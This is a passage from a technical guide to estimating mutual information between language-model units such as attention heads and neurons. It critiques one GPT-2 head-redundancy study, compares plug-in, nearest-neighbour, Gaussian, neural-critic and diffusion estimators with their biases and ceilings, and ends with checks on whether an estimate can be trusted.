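Bouchaffra describes the symbols in two ways, and whether they were all different depends on which is right. In the methods section, a symbol is the index of the key with the highest attention weight, which is a single position in the text. In the experiments section, it is the sequence of these indices. Single positions could give 6.215 only if the 500 examples produced 500 different positions, which is implausible because GSM8K problems are usually a few sentences long. The reported figures fit the sequence, which is nearly always unique to its example, if only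 because the texts differ in length.

The three-head result follows the same pattern. For heads 0, 1 and 2 in GPT-2's first layer, Bouchaffra reports a dividend of −5.403. Suppose that heads 0 and 2 have a different symbol for every example and that head 1 has some repeated symbols, with a plug-in entropy of h. Every pair of heads, and all three together, then have a joint entropy of ln 500. The co-information is

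H₀ + H₁ + H₂ − H₀₁ − H₀₂ − H₁₂ + H₀₁₂ = (2 ln 500 + h) − 3 ln 500 + ln 500 = h.

The three-head value therefore has the same magnitude as the entropy of head 1 alone. Two results that Bouchaffra reports are consistent with h = 5.403: head 1 has a lower entropy than the other heads, and the pairwise values in this layer range from about 5.4 to 6.2.

The main text sets a group's value equal to its joint entropy, but the general formula for dividends would then make the pairs negative and this triple positive. The appendix instead sets the value to *minus* the joint entropy, plus a constant for each head. Only the minus sign gives positive pairs with negative triples. A negative triple then corresponds to positive co-information, so "redundancy" is the right word.

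Bouchaffra found that every triple in all three models was negative. If even one of the three heads has a different symbol for every example, the dividend equals minus the plug-in MI between the other two heads, which can never be positive. The sign would be the same for heads with no relationship at all. (Biased MI values distort estimates of synergy more generally, as the section on estimating the decomposition explains.)

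These calculations use only the published figures, but Bouchaffra links to the code and data, so anyone could check them by counting the distinct symbols for each head. The calculations show that 500 examples with such fine-grained symbols would give the same numbers whether or not the heads are redundant. The Miller–Madow correction would not help, since it would subtract 499² / 1,000, or about 249 nats, from an estimate of 6.2 nats.

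Bouchaffra also tested the approach by removing heads from GPT-2. He scored each head by adding its entropy to half the sum of its MI with the other heads in its layer, then removed the lowest-scoring heads first. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose from 28.4 to 33.4 on GSM8K when 20% of heads were removed this way, and to about 38.0 when 20% were removed at random. When no more than 12% of heads were removed, random removal sometimes did better.

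The advantage over random removal at 20% is evidence that the score picks out heads GPT-2 can better do without, but not that the MI values measure redundancy. If nearly all heads are saturated, a head with repeated symbols has an MI equal to its own entropy h with each of the 11 other heads, so its score is h + 11h/2 = 6.5h. The ranking then largely reflects how much each head's attention pattern varies from example to example. Heads with repetitive patterns may well matter less, but ranking heads by their own entropy might find them just as well. Bouchaffra compares the score only with random removal.

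### Distances to neighbours

Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, avoid bins altogether. Their estimator, usually called KSG, uses the distances between samples.

1. For each sample (xᵢ, yᵢ), find its k-th nearest neighbour among the other samples, with k typically a small number such as 3. The distance between two samples is the larger of their distance in x and their distance in y.
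2. Count the samples whose x value is closer to xᵢ than that distance, whatever their y value. Call this number nx. Do the same for y to get ny.
3. Average over all samples and compute Î = ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(nx + 1) + ψ(ny + 1)].

Here ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If we replace ψ with the logarithm and ignore the 1s, each sample contributes

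ln [ (k/N) / ((nx/N) × (ny/N)) ].

The numerator is the share of samples near sample i in both variables. The denominator is the share we would expect if x and y were independent. The estimate is therefore an average log ratio, like the plug-in formula, but it uses a neighbourhood around each sample instead of fixed bins. These neighbourhoods are smaller where samples are denser.

Kraskov and colleagues use the same neighbour distance for all three entropies, so that much of the error cancels when the entropies are combined. Estimating each entropy separately would involve different distance scales, and the errors would probably not cancel. Their second version uses a separate width for each variable and does better in very high dimensions.

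Kraskov and colleagues found no systematic error in the KSG estimator when the variables were independent, for any distribution, sample size or k they tried. They conjectured that the estimator is exact under independence but had no proof.

Nearest-neighbour estimators are inaccurate when two variables depend strongly on each other. Gao, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Efficient Estimation of Mutual Information for Strongly Dependent Variables*, traced the error to an assumption in the derivation that the density of samples is constant within each neighbourhood. If y is almost a function of x, the samples lie along a thin line, and a rectangle around k of them is mostly empty. Treating the density as uniform across the rectangle makes the dependence look weaker than it is.

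They also proved that the estimate has a ceiling. A sample's k nearest neighbours are also close to it in x alone and in y alone, so in the second version nx and ny are at least k. For two single-number variables, this limits the estimate to

Î ≤ ψ(N) − ψ(k) − 1/k,

which is 5.65 nats for 1,000 samples and k = 3. Since the ceiling grows only with the logarithm of N, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the true MI. Measuring 10 nats to within 0.1 takes at least 20,000 samples with k = 1, and measuring 15 nats takes at least 3 million. In simulations, Gao and colleagues needed even more than their bound. (Guaranteed lower bounds on MI face a similar limit, which the next section covers.)

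The ceiling matters for two neurons that nearly duplicate each other, or for a neuron and a logit difference that it largely determines. If one variable is an exact function of the other and the true MI is infinite, the estimate depends mostly on N and k. When the target is a label with a few values, the true MI is small enough that the ceiling doesn't matter.

Gao and colleagues proposed a correction that fits a rectangle to each group of neighbours, rotated to match the direction in which they spread, and uses its smaller volume. Evenly scattered points also fit into a somewhat smaller rotated rectangle by chance, so the correction applies only when the volume shrinks by more than a set factor. In tests with 5,000 samples, the corrected estimate kept rising with the true MI after KSG had levelled off. A follow-up, *Estimating Mutual Information by Local Gaussian Approximation* (2015), replaces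 the uniform density with a Gaussian fitted around each point.

KSG also fails when many samples have identical values. ReLU neurons output exactly zero for many inputs, and rounding can make other activations equal. When the target is a label, an adapted version of KSG finds the k-th nearest sample with the same label and counts all samples within that distance. If many samples are identical, the distance is zero and the count includes the whole group instead of a few neighbours. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* reports five networks in which between 23% and 78% of test inputs had identical activity in the last hidden layer. Plug-in estimates for these networks were between 0.2 and 0.9 bits, while raw KSG estimates were between −3.07 and 0.15 bits, with four of the five negative. One network classified 98.2% of test inputs correctly, yet its KSG estimate was zero after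 the usual step of replacing negative values with zero. *Quantifying the informativity of emission lines to infer physical conditions* (2024), an astronomy paper that uses KSG, mentions adding a little noise as one way to handle duplicates.

Rescaling one variable can also change the KSG estimate, because it can change which samples are nearest neighbours, even though the true MI stays the same. Researchers therefore usually put both variables on a common scale first.

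High dimensions are the main obstacle for heads and layers. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025) roughly estimate in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* that, if each coordinate has a range A and the density has features of size a, the number of samples must be much larger than A/a raised to the power of the total number of dimensions. Even with A/a = 2, two 64-dimensional head outputs would need far more than 2¹²⁸ samples. Abdelaleem and colleagues put the practical limit for binning and neighbour methods at around 10 dimensions in total.

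### Gaussian fits

If two vectors are jointly Gaussian, their correlations determine their MI exactly. The calculation uses canonical correlations.

1. Find a direction in each vector's space such that the projections onto the two directions have the highest possible correlation, ρ₁.
2. Find the next pair of directions in the same way, requiring the new projections to be uncorrelated with all earlier ones. Continue until the smaller space has no dimensions left.
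3. Compute Î = −½ Σ ln(1 − ρᵢ²).

For two single numbers there is only one correlation, and a value of 0.9 gives 0.83 nats.

The first two steps search for correlations, and in a finite sample they find some even between independent vectors. The chi-square result for counts gives the size of the effect here too. Each free parameter that independence would fix at zero adds 1/(2N) nats to the average estimate. A table of counts has (Kx−1)(Ky−1) such parameters, and two vectors of dx and dy dimensions have dx × dy covariances between them, so

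bias ≈ dx·dy / (2N).

With 1,000 samples, two independent 64-dimensional head outputs therefore have an estimated MI of 4,096/2,000, or about 2 nats, although their true MI is zero. An exact calculation for Gaussian data gives 2.19 nats. The estimate's standard deviation across datasets is only about 0.05 nats, so repeating the measurement on new data would give nearly the same wrong value.

This bias is easier to remove than the bias of counts. For Gaussian data it depends only on N and the two dimensions, not on how strongly the vectors depend on each other, so subtracting 2.19 nats makes the estimate correct on average. The correction fails when the dimensions add up to N or more, because some canonical correlations are then exactly 1 and the estimate is infinite. Two residual vectors with 4,096 entries each therefore need more than 8,192 samples for a finite estimate.

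Reducing each vector to its 8 directions of greatest variance cuts the bias to 64/2,000 = 0.03 nats. It can also discard what the two vectors share, which may lie in directions of low variance. Abdelaleem and colleagues note that compressing the two variables separately has sometimes missed the shared signal.

The bigger risk is that the data are not Gaussian. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that the formula matched the true MI for 10-dimensional Gaussian vectors but failed when they cubed the entries of one vector, although cubing is reversible and so leaves MI unchanged. For two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.9, cubing one lowers the correlation to 0.70 and the formula's result from 0.83 to 0.33 nats. When each variable is a single number, replacing each value with the Gaussian value of the same rank undoes this kind of distortion.

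The Gaussian formula can also overestimate MI. If two neurons are always on together or off together, and each state occurs half the time, their true MI is 1 bit. But their correlation is 1, so the formula gives infinity. A Gaussian estimate is therefore not a safe lower bound for units with on-off behaviour.

### Matching the estimator to the summary

The choice depends mostly on the number of dimensions and on whether the values are discrete.

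| Summary and target | Estimator | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| On-off or coarsely binned neuron, with a label | Plug-in with Miller–Madow | Far more samples than cells |
| Most-attended position, with a label | Plug-in with Miller–Madow, after merging rare positions | Few distinct symbols per sample |
| Activation, norm or projection, with another single number | KSG | Few ties, and MI well below ln N |
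| Activation, norm or projection, with a label | KSG adapted for labels, or plug-in with few bins | Few ties for KSG |
| Head output vector, with another vector | Gaussian formula, with its bias subtracted | Nearly Gaussian data, and N well above the total dimension |

The KSG estimator can estimate the MI between two heads' norms from a few thousand prompts, which is probably part of why researchers use norms even though they discard information.

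None of the three estimators is adequate for full vectors with nonlinear dependence. The Gaussian formula is still worth computing as a check on more flexible methods. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that an estimator that fails where this linear method succeeds is not using all the structure in the data. Foresti and colleagues compared KSG and a related neighbour method with several neural estimators and found that each class of methods did best under some conditions. A neural estimator therefore isn't automatically better for single numbers or short vectors.

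## Estimating with trained networks

Nearest-neighbour methods need too many samples beyond about ten dimensions, and Gaussian fits miss nonlinear dependence. Researchers therefore train neural networks to estimate MI between long vectors such as head outputs. The most common approach is to train a network to distinguish pairs of values that occurred together from pairs that did not.

### From classifying pairs to MI

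Suppose a researcher runs a model on many prompts and records two units, X and Y, each time. A joint pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) comes from one prompt. A shuffled pair (xᵢ, yⱼ) combines values from two different prompts, which removes any dependence between them. MI is an average over joint pairs:

I(X;Y) = average of ln r(x,y), where r(x,y) = p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)).

The ratio r is how many times more common a pair is among joint pairs than among shuffled ones.

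A classifier can learn r without estimating the probabilities themselves. Trained on equal numbers of joint and shuffled pairs, the best possible classifier gives a pair the probability r/(1 + r) of being joint. The odds are then r to 1, so the log odds are ln r, and their average over joint pairs is the MI. A network that scores pairs this way is called a critic, and its score is written T(x,y).

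The neuron in the earlier example matches tense 90% of the time, and both tenses are equally common. Matches make up 90% of joint pairs and 50% of shuffled pairs, so the ratio r is 1.8 for a match and 0.2 for a mismatch. The MI is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.37 nats, as before.

Abdelaleem and colleagues describe two common designs. A joint critic feeds both vectors into a single network. A separable critic uses one network to turn x into a shorter vector and another to do the same for y, and its score is the dot product of the two shorter vectors. Scoring every combination of n values of x and n values of y takes n² passes through a joint critic, but only 2n passes through the networks of a separable critic, followed by dot products, which take little compute.

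### Three lower bounds

An imperfect critic gets some ratios wrong, so its average log odds could be too high or too low. Researchers instead use formulas whose values cannot exceed the true MI, provided their averages are exact. In these formulas, J is an average over joint pairs and S is an average over shuffled pairs.

- Donsker–Varadhan, the basis of MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimation): I ≥ J[T] − ln S[e^T]
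- NWJ, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan: I ≥ J[T] − S[e^(T−1)]
- InfoNCE, which comes from a method called contrastive predictive coding: I ≥ the average over i of ln [ e^T(xᵢ,yᵢ) / ((1/n) Σⱼ e^T(xᵢ,yⱼ)) ], in a batch of n joint pairs

McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give a short proof of the first bound. Multiplying the probability of every shuffled pair by e^T, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, gives the joint distribution that the critic implies. The true MI minus the bound is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the real joint distribution and the implied one. KL divergence is the average log ratio of two distributions' probabilities, which is never negative and is zero only when the distributions match.

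For the tense neuron, a perfect critic gives 0.37 nats with both the Donsker–Varadhan and NWJ formulas. A critic that scores every pair at half its log ratio gives 0.30 nats with Donsker–Varadhan. The NWJ formula, which requires adding 1 to each score, gives 0.29 nats for the same critic. Raising the bound therefore improves both the critic and the estimate.

InfoNCE treats each row of the batch as a multiple-choice question: given xᵢ, which of the n y values came from the same prompt?

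One training step with a batch of 128 goes as follows.

1. Draw 128 prompts and record both units on each, giving 128 joint pairs.
2. Score all 128 × 128 combinations. The 128 on the diagonal are joint pairs and the other 16,256 are shuffled.
3. Put the scores into one of the formulas.
4. Adjust the critic's weights slightly in the direction that raises the result.

After thousands of such steps, the researcher computes the formula on prompts not used in training. The critic can memorise which training values belong together, so the formula could give a far too high result on the training prompts.

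*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) derives these formulas within one framework, along with others that trade bias against variance.

### What goes wrong when MI is high

Suppose X and Y are identical copies of a symbol with 22,026 equally likely values, so their MI is ln 22,026 ≈ 10 nats. The ratio r is 22,026 for a matching pair and 0 for any other. A set of 128 independent shuffled pairs contains no match 99.4% of the time.

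With a perfect critic, NWJ gives 11 nats on those sets. When one match turns up, the second term of the formula jumps to 22,026/128 = 172 and the estimate falls to −161. The long-run average is exactly 10, but hardly any single estimate is useful.

Song and Ermon (2019) proved in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* that this problem is general. Even with a perfect critic, the variance of the NWJ estimate is at least (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the mutual information in nats and n is the number of shuffled pairs. When I = 10 and n = 128, the standard deviation is at least 13 nats. Reducing it to 0.1 nats would take over 2 million independent shuffled pairs, compared with about 170 when I = 1. MINE has the same minimum variance when n is large.

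MINE also stops being a lower bound on finite batches, because it subtracts the logarithm of a sample average, which is on average lower than the logarithm of the true average. For example, a critic that scores matches at 10 and mismatches at −5 gives a bound of 9.99 nats with exact averages. But a typical set of 128 shuffled pairs contains no match, so the logarithm is −5 and MINE returns 15 nats. Lowering the mismatch score further would raise this estimate without limit.

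InfoNCE has low variance, but its estimate cannot exceed ln n, where n is the batch size. The numerator of each fraction is also one of the n terms averaged in the denominator, so no fraction can exceed n. For a batch of 128, the limit is 4.85 nats, or 7 bits. Measuring 10 nats would take a batch of at least about 22,000, and a joint critic would then need about 485 million scores per step.

Song and Ermon proposed SMILE, which limits e^T to the range from e^−τ to e^τ, but only in the average over shuffled pairs:

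SMILE = J[T] − ln S[clip(e^T, e^−τ, e^τ)].

With τ = 1, the critic from the MINE example gives 11 nats without a match and 10.95 with one. SMILE therefore removes nearly all the variance but adds a bias of 1 nat, which more data would not remove. The result is also no longer a lower bound. In Song and Ermon's tests, SMILE's variance could be nearly a hundred times smaller than NWJ's, with similar bias. Lowering τ always reduced the variance, but its effect on bias depended on the data and the critic. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that SMILE overestimated high MI between 10-dimensional Gaussian vectors.

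### A limit on every guaranteed lower bound

A different formula would not remove the obstacle, because no high-confidence lower bound on MI that holds for every distribution can grow faster than the logarithm of the sample size. McAllester and Stratos studied procedures that take N joint pairs and return a number that is no higher than the true MI with 99% probability, whatever the distribution. They proved that, for N of at least 50, this number is at most 2 ln N + 5 with at least 96% probability.

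Suppose X and Y are copies of a symbol with an astronomical number of equally likely values, so that all N samples differ. The argument compares this distribution with a decoy, in which the symbol has only kN² equally likely values, for some fairly large k. The decoy's N samples form about N²/2 pairs, each of which matches with probability 1/(kN²), so the chance of any repeat is only about 1/(2k), and the two datasets look alike. A lower bound that is valid for both distributions therefore cannot exceed the decoy's MI, which is 2 ln N + ln k. McAllester and Stratos build a similar decoy for any distribution by keeping its most common values and replacing the rest with a limited number of equally likely ones.

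Under this theorem, certifying 20 nats takes at least 1,800 joint pairs. The requirement is far higher for procedures that learn about the shuffled distribution only from independent shuffled pairs. Even if such a procedure has complete knowledge of the joint distribution, its guaranteed bound cannot exceed ln N, where N now counts shuffled pairs. Certifying 20 nats then takes e²⁰, or about 500 million, of them. An event with a probability of 1/N has at least a one-in-four chance of being absent from N samples, and its contribution to the average of e^T could be large enough to bring the true bound down to ln N. (Recombining 22,000 prompts would also give about 500 million shuffled pairs, but they would not be independent.)

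This contradicts a theorem in the original MINE paper, by Belghazi and colleagues, according to which far fewer samples are enough for accurate estimates. McAllester and Stratos found an error in the theorem's proof, which used the range of T instead of the range of e^T.

Despite the theorem, a researcher can still make assumptions about the distribution, as the Gaussian formula does, or accept an estimate without a guarantee. Upper bounds are also easier. If the researcher knows p(y|x), for instance because they made Y by adding Gaussian noise to a layer's activity, then the average of ln p(y|x) − ln q(y) is an upper bound on MI for any distribution q. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* describes this bound and the many uses of a learned q.

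McAllester and Stratos propose estimating mutual information as a difference of entropies. One model is trained to predict X alone and another to predict X from Y. The estimate is the first model's average cross-entropy loss minus the second's. Each model's expected loss is an upper bound on the corresponding entropy, H(X) or H(X|Y), and the error from estimating that loss on N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. But the difference between two upper bounds can be too high or too low, so the estimate is not guaranteed to be either an upper or a lower bound on the mutual information.

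The comparison with critic methods used 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors and 3,000 training steps, with 128 new samples per step. All values are in nats.

| True MI | InfoNCE | NWJ | MINE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 1.99 | 2.57 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 9.25 | 9.38 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 50.46 | 34.56 | 104.18 |

These are best cases for every method, because McAllester and Stratos chose each one's settings to bring its final estimate close to the true value. The difference of entropies was also helped by using Gaussian models on Gaussian data, although logistic models did almost as well. On real text, where the true value is unknown, it estimated the MI at 120 bits between related news articles and 55 bits between English sentences and their German translations. For shuffled pairs, whose true MI is zero, it estimated about −2.5 bits.

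### Learning the distributions

The difference of entropies is one of the generative estimators, which learn distributions instead of scoring pairs. A simple generative estimator learns p(x,y), p(x) and p(y) separately, then averages the log of p(x,y)/(p(x)p(y)). Foresti and colleagues note that this can be badly biased, because the learned p(x,y) usually implies a different p(x) and p(y) from the ones learned separately.

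One way around this is to use normalizing flows, which are networks made of invertible steps. Researchers train one flow to turn X into a Gaussian vector and another to do the same for Y. Invertible functions leave MI unchanged, so researchers can then apply the Gaussian formula to the transformed vectors.

This method can fail because two Gaussian variables need not be jointly Gaussian. If X is Gaussian and Y is X multiplied by a random sign, both are Gaussian and their correlation is zero. The formula gives an MI of zero, but the true MI is infinite because Y has the same magnitude as X. Foresti and colleagues cite a bound on this kind of error. If the fitted distributions are consistent with one another, the error is at most the KL divergence between the true joint distribution and the fitted one. Abdelaleem and colleagues note that flows don't reduce the number of samples needed, because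 they keep the number of dimensions the same.

Diffusion estimators such as MINDE use the mathematics behind image generators. They add increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to X and train a network to learn the score at each noise level. The score is the gradient of the log density, and it points towards more probable values. MINDE's conditional version learns one score for the noisy x alone and another for the noisy x given y. If Y carries no information about X, the two are identical. Otherwise, with t as the variance of the added noise,

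I(X;Y) = ½ ∫ average of ‖score(xₜ given y) − score(xₜ)‖² dt, from t = 0 upwards.

For two Gaussian variables with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the average squared difference is 1/(1 − ρ² + t) − 1/(1 + t). Half its integral over t from 0 to ∞ is −½ ln(1 − ρ²), which matches the Gaussian formula for mutual information.

The integral contains no average of e^T and is not capped at the logarithm of the batch size. But in practice it has to start slightly above t = 0, and strong dependence shows up mainly at very low noise levels. In an example from Foresti and colleagues, the correlation is 1 − 10⁻⁹ and the true MI is 10 nats. Starting the integral at t = 0.001 would give only 3.5 nats. Starting closer to zero recovers more but requires more samples.

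### Compressing the data first

Another approach reduces each vector to fewer dimensions with a separate network, then runs an ordinary estimator on the results. This can discard information the two vectors share, as can keeping only the directions of greatest variance.

Abdelaleem and colleagues instead compress both vectors together, inside the critic. Each embedding network outputs a distribution and the critic scores random draws from it, Z_X and Z_Y. Training minimises

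I(X;Z_X) + I(Y;Z_Y) − β I(Z_X;Z_Y).

The first two terms penalise detail in the embeddings, which makes it harder for the critic to memorise individual samples. The last term rewards information the embeddings share, and β sets its weight. Abdelaleem and colleagues argue that the number of samples needed then depends on how many dimensions the shared structure has, rather than on the length of the vectors. On synthetic 500-dimensional vectors with a simple shared structure, they report reliable estimates from as few as 256 samples, using checks described in the next section.

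### Testing the estimators against known answers

Comparing estimators requires data with known MI, and for years researchers mostly used Gaussian vectors. Song and Ermon also tested estimators after cubing the entries of one vector in each pair. A flow-based estimator did best on the Gaussian data but poorly on the cubed data.

The true MI between images was unknown, so the estimators were tested on properties that any correct estimate must have. One test estimated the MI between an image and a partly hidden copy of it, which should double when two independent images are used instead of one. With InfoNCE, MINE and SMILE, the estimate doubled only when very little of each image was visible, and it hardly rose at all when the visible area was larger. A generative method's estimate doubled almost perfectly, but the method failed to return zero for independent inputs.

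In 2023, Czyż and colleagues introduced a broader set of 40 test datasets with known MI. Most had few dimensions, and neighbour methods already did well on them.

The benchmark of Foresti and colleagues builds known MI into more complicated data in two ways. The first starts with a simple pair of variables and applies invertible functions, including flows that bend Gaussian samples into shapes such as interlocking crescents. The second uses real images. To give two images a shared class label, it samples a digit and then picks two random images of that digit. If the digit is recognisable and the images share nothing else, their MI is the entropy of the digit, which is at most ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats. To build in a continuous dependence, it samples two correlated brightness values and applies each to a separate image.

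For Gaussian vectors with 100,000 training samples, the average estimates in nats were:

| Estimator | 1 dimension, true MI 2 | 4 dimensions, true MI 8 | 16 dimensions, true MI 32 | 64 dimensions, true MI 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE | 1.80 | 5.95 | 6.24 | 6.24 |
| NWJ | 1.97 | 5.71 | 6.05 | 5.84 |
| MINE | 1.98 | 6.66 | 9.81 | 9.51 |
| KSG | 2.00 | 7.38 | 8.14 | 4.95 |
| MINDE (conditional) | 1.97 | 7.81 | 31.00 | 99.58 |

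InfoNCE's limit of 6.24 nats is ln 512, which suggests a batch size of 512. Its estimates varied least at 64 dimensions, with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁴ across ten random seeds, even though they were 122 nats too low. Plug-in estimates also vary little despite being inaccurate when every sample has its own symbol.

MINDE's advantage at high MI depends on having enough data. In the 4-dimensional case with a true MI of 8 nats, it estimated 360 nats from 100 samples, 28.9 from 1,000 and 8.1 from 10,000. MINE stayed between 6.2 and 6.8 at all three sample sizes. MINDE's estimates also changed when the data were transformed in a way that preserves MI. At 64 dimensions, with a true MI of 128 nats, replacing each Gaussian value with its rank on a uniform scale reduced MINDE's estimate from about 100 to 50.

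For images, Foresti and colleagues report errors instead of estimates. They first used a trained network to convert the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 to short feature vectors, but they used the handwritten digits in MNIST as raw pixels.

| Data and true MI, in nats | InfoNCE | MINE | NWJ | KSG | MINDE (conditional) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 class, 16 features, 2.3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
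| CIFAR-10 class, 512 features, 2.3 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | too slow | unstable |
| MNIST class, raw pixels, 2.3 | too slow | 0.40 | 1.36 | too slow | 0.51 |
| MNIST brightness, raw pixels, 5 | too slow | 2.30 | 3.49 | too slow | 0.93 |

Foresti and colleagues conclude that no estimator is best in every setting. Neighbour methods were best in low dimensions and needed the least computation. Critics worked on long feature vectors when MI was low, but their estimates levelled off when it was high. MINDE did best on vectors with high MI when there were plenty of samples.

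Critics failed on raw CIFAR-10 images but were nearly perfect on the extracted features, so Foresti and colleagues recommend compressing the data first, even for neural estimators. But this comparison probably overstates the benefit of compression, because the paired images share only their class, which good image features tend to preserve. Two attention heads might share information that a general-purpose compressor discards.

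For some data, no method gave accurate estimates. In one test, X and Y usually took the same fixed symbol, and rare events carried most of the information. At a true MI of 5 nats, the errors were 1.8 nats for KSG, 1.9 for InfoNCE and 1.1 for conditional MINDE. Neurons that are inactive on most text may pose a similar problem. Limited numerical precision can also make high MI hard to estimate. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.999999 have an MI of 6.56 nats, and raising the correlation by one millionth, which is close to the rounding error of 32-bit numbers, makes the MI infinite.

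None of these datasets come from inside a language model, where the exact MI between full vectors usually reaches its maximum, the entropy of the prompts. A perfect critic would therefore reach InfoNCE's ceiling for almost any pair of heads. A lower result on new prompts reflects what the critic failed to learn, so it is closer to usable information than to MI. Comparing pairs of heads therefore requires the same critic design, batch size and amount of training for every pair.

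## Checking whether an estimate can be trusted

The true MI between two units of a language model is unknown, but a researcher can test the estimator on data where the true MI is known, or check that its estimates have the properties true MI must have. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most demanding. They assume independent samples, such as one token position from each of many prompts. Tokens pooled from one text are not independent, and the end of the section covers that case.

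### Shuffling the pairs

A shuffle test keeps the X values in place, reassigns the Y values at random among the prompts, and repeats the estimate. Shuffling removes the dependence between X and Y, so the result should be close to zero. A few hundred shuffles give a range of values to compare with the real estimate. If 3 of 200 shuffled estimates are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is 4/201, or about 0.02.

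A trained critic has to be retrained on every shuffled dataset. A critic trained on the real pairs cannot have memorised the shuffled ones, so reusing it would hide overfitting.

Researchers sometimes subtract the average estimate on shuffled data from the estimate on the real data. This works for the Gaussian formula, whose bias is the same whether or not the vectors depend on each other. It fails for a saturated plug-in estimate, where the subtraction gives zero whatever the true MI is.

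### Changing the sample size

For the two independent 32-bin neurons in the earlier example, Bâ's formula gives a bias of 0.48 nats with 1,000 samples, 0.24 with 2,000 and 0.12 with 4,000. Plotted against 1/N, these values lie on a straight line that reaches the true MI of zero at 1/N = 0. An estimate that drifts as N changes may therefore be biased.

Holmes and Nemenman (2019), in *Estimation of mutual information for real-valued data with error bars*, turn this into a procedure for KSG. They split the data at random into n non-overlapping subsets, for n from 1 to 10, and estimate MI on each subset. The scatter between subsets gives an error bar, and they treat drift in the estimate as n changes as evidence of bias only if it is much larger than the error bar. They choose the number of neighbours k that gives no visible drift and the smallest scatter. They don't extrapolate to infinite N,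 because it is unknown how KSG's bias depends on N.

The subsets must not contain repeated samples. The bootstrap, a standard way to get error bars, draws samples with replacement, and KSG treats the resulting duplicates as fine detail with high MI. For Gaussian data with a true MI of 0.32 bits, estimates from 20 independent datasets of 200 samples averaged 0.32 bits, but bootstrapping a single dataset gave 1.32 bits.

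### Planting a known MI

Shuffling cannot reveal an estimate that is too low. To detect one, a researcher needs data with a known MI above zero and the same dimensions and sample size as the real data.

One way to get test data with a known MI is to modify the model's own activations. Shuffling the pairs makes the two heads' vectors independent. If we then draw two Gaussian numbers with a correlation of 0.9 for each pair of vectors, and replace one coordinate of each vector with one of the numbers, the MI is 0.83 nats, all of it from the planted numbers. Rotating each vector spreads the signal over all coordinates without changing the MI.

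The same-class pairing used for image benchmarks can also produce attention-head data with a known MI. It pairs one head's output on a past-tense prompt with the other head's output on a different past-tense prompt, and does the same for the present tense. The MI is 1 bit if each output determines the tense, the two tenses are equally common, and the paired prompts share nothing else.

Foresti and colleagues found that all the estimators they tested did much worse after invertible flows transformed the Gaussian data into other distributions, so success on plain Gaussian data is weak evidence that an estimator is reliable. The planted values should also include one at least as high as the real estimate, because an estimator that cannot exceed 4.85 nats may look accurate at 1 nat.

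The table shows why one check is not enough.

| Problem | After shuffling | With more samples | With planted MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in MI with a label, nearly every sample has its own symbol | As high as before | Flat | Too high |
| Gaussian formula with few samples | Well above zero | Falls | Too high |
| KSG with very strong dependence | Near zero | Rises slowly | Too low |
| InfoNCE at its ceiling | Near zero | Flat | Too low |

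### Self-consistency

Song and Ermon proposed three tests for data whose MI is unknown, including the doubling test they ran on images. In the other two, the estimate should be zero when the variables are independent, and it should not rise when a variable is processed.

For a head, the processing test requires the estimated MI between the vector's norm and tense to be no higher than the estimated MI between the full vector and tense. For the doubling test, we pair the prompts at random and join the two X vectors in each pair into one long vector, and likewise the two Y vectors. Pairing halves the number of samples, so the single-prompt estimate should also use half the data.

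Song and Ermon ran the data-processing test on images. They added a more heavily masked copy to a partly masked image, which should not change the estimated mutual information. InfoNCE and SMILE passed, but MINE failed on handwritten digits and a generative method failed on colour photographs.

An estimator can pass all three tests and still be wrong, as one that always returned half the true MI would. *MINDE* (2023) reports excellent results for its diffusion estimator on all three tests, using digit images compressed by an autoencoder. Abdelaleem and colleagues later ran two versions of MINDE on 500-dimensional data with a true MI of 4 bits, and got 131 and 412 bits.

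### A full protocol for trained critics

Abdelaleem and colleagues combine several of these ideas into a protocol that returns either an estimate with an error bar or a report of failure. It uses a separable critic whose compressed vectors have length k.

1. Start with InfoNCE. If the estimate is close to the logarithm of the batch size, use larger batches or switch to SMILE. If InfoNCE and SMILE differ substantially, use SMILE with the critic that penalises detail in the compressed vectors.
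2. Train for up to 100 epochs, computing the estimate on both the training data and a held-out batch after each epoch. Find the epoch where the held-out estimate peaks, and take the training estimate from that epoch.
3. Split the data into γ equal, non-overlapping subsets, for γ from 1 to 10, and repeat step 2 on every subset.
4. Begin with k = 1 and increase it until the estimates stop rising. Use the smallest k on this plateau, or one slightly larger.
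5. Fit the curve a₀ + a₁γ + a₂γ² to the estimates, giving each subset a weight of 1/γ, and compute δ = |a₂/a₁|. If δ is above 0.1, drop the largest γ and fit again.
6. If the range shrinks to γ ≤ 5, report that the estimate is unreliable. Otherwise fit a straight line and report its value at γ = 0, with the line's prediction interval. Also check that the points at large γ do not fall systematically below the line.

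Each subset has N/γ samples, so γ = 0 corresponds to infinite data. Under the protocol, the extrapolation to γ = 0 must be linear, because if the squared term matters, higher powers probably matter too.

Step 2 departs from the usual practice of reporting the held-out value. The argument for this is that a critic fitted to one sample will, on average, score lower on a second sample than a critic fitted to the second sample would. So if the training estimate is right, the held-out estimate is too low. This doesn't prove that the training estimate is right; the evidence for that comes from simulations.

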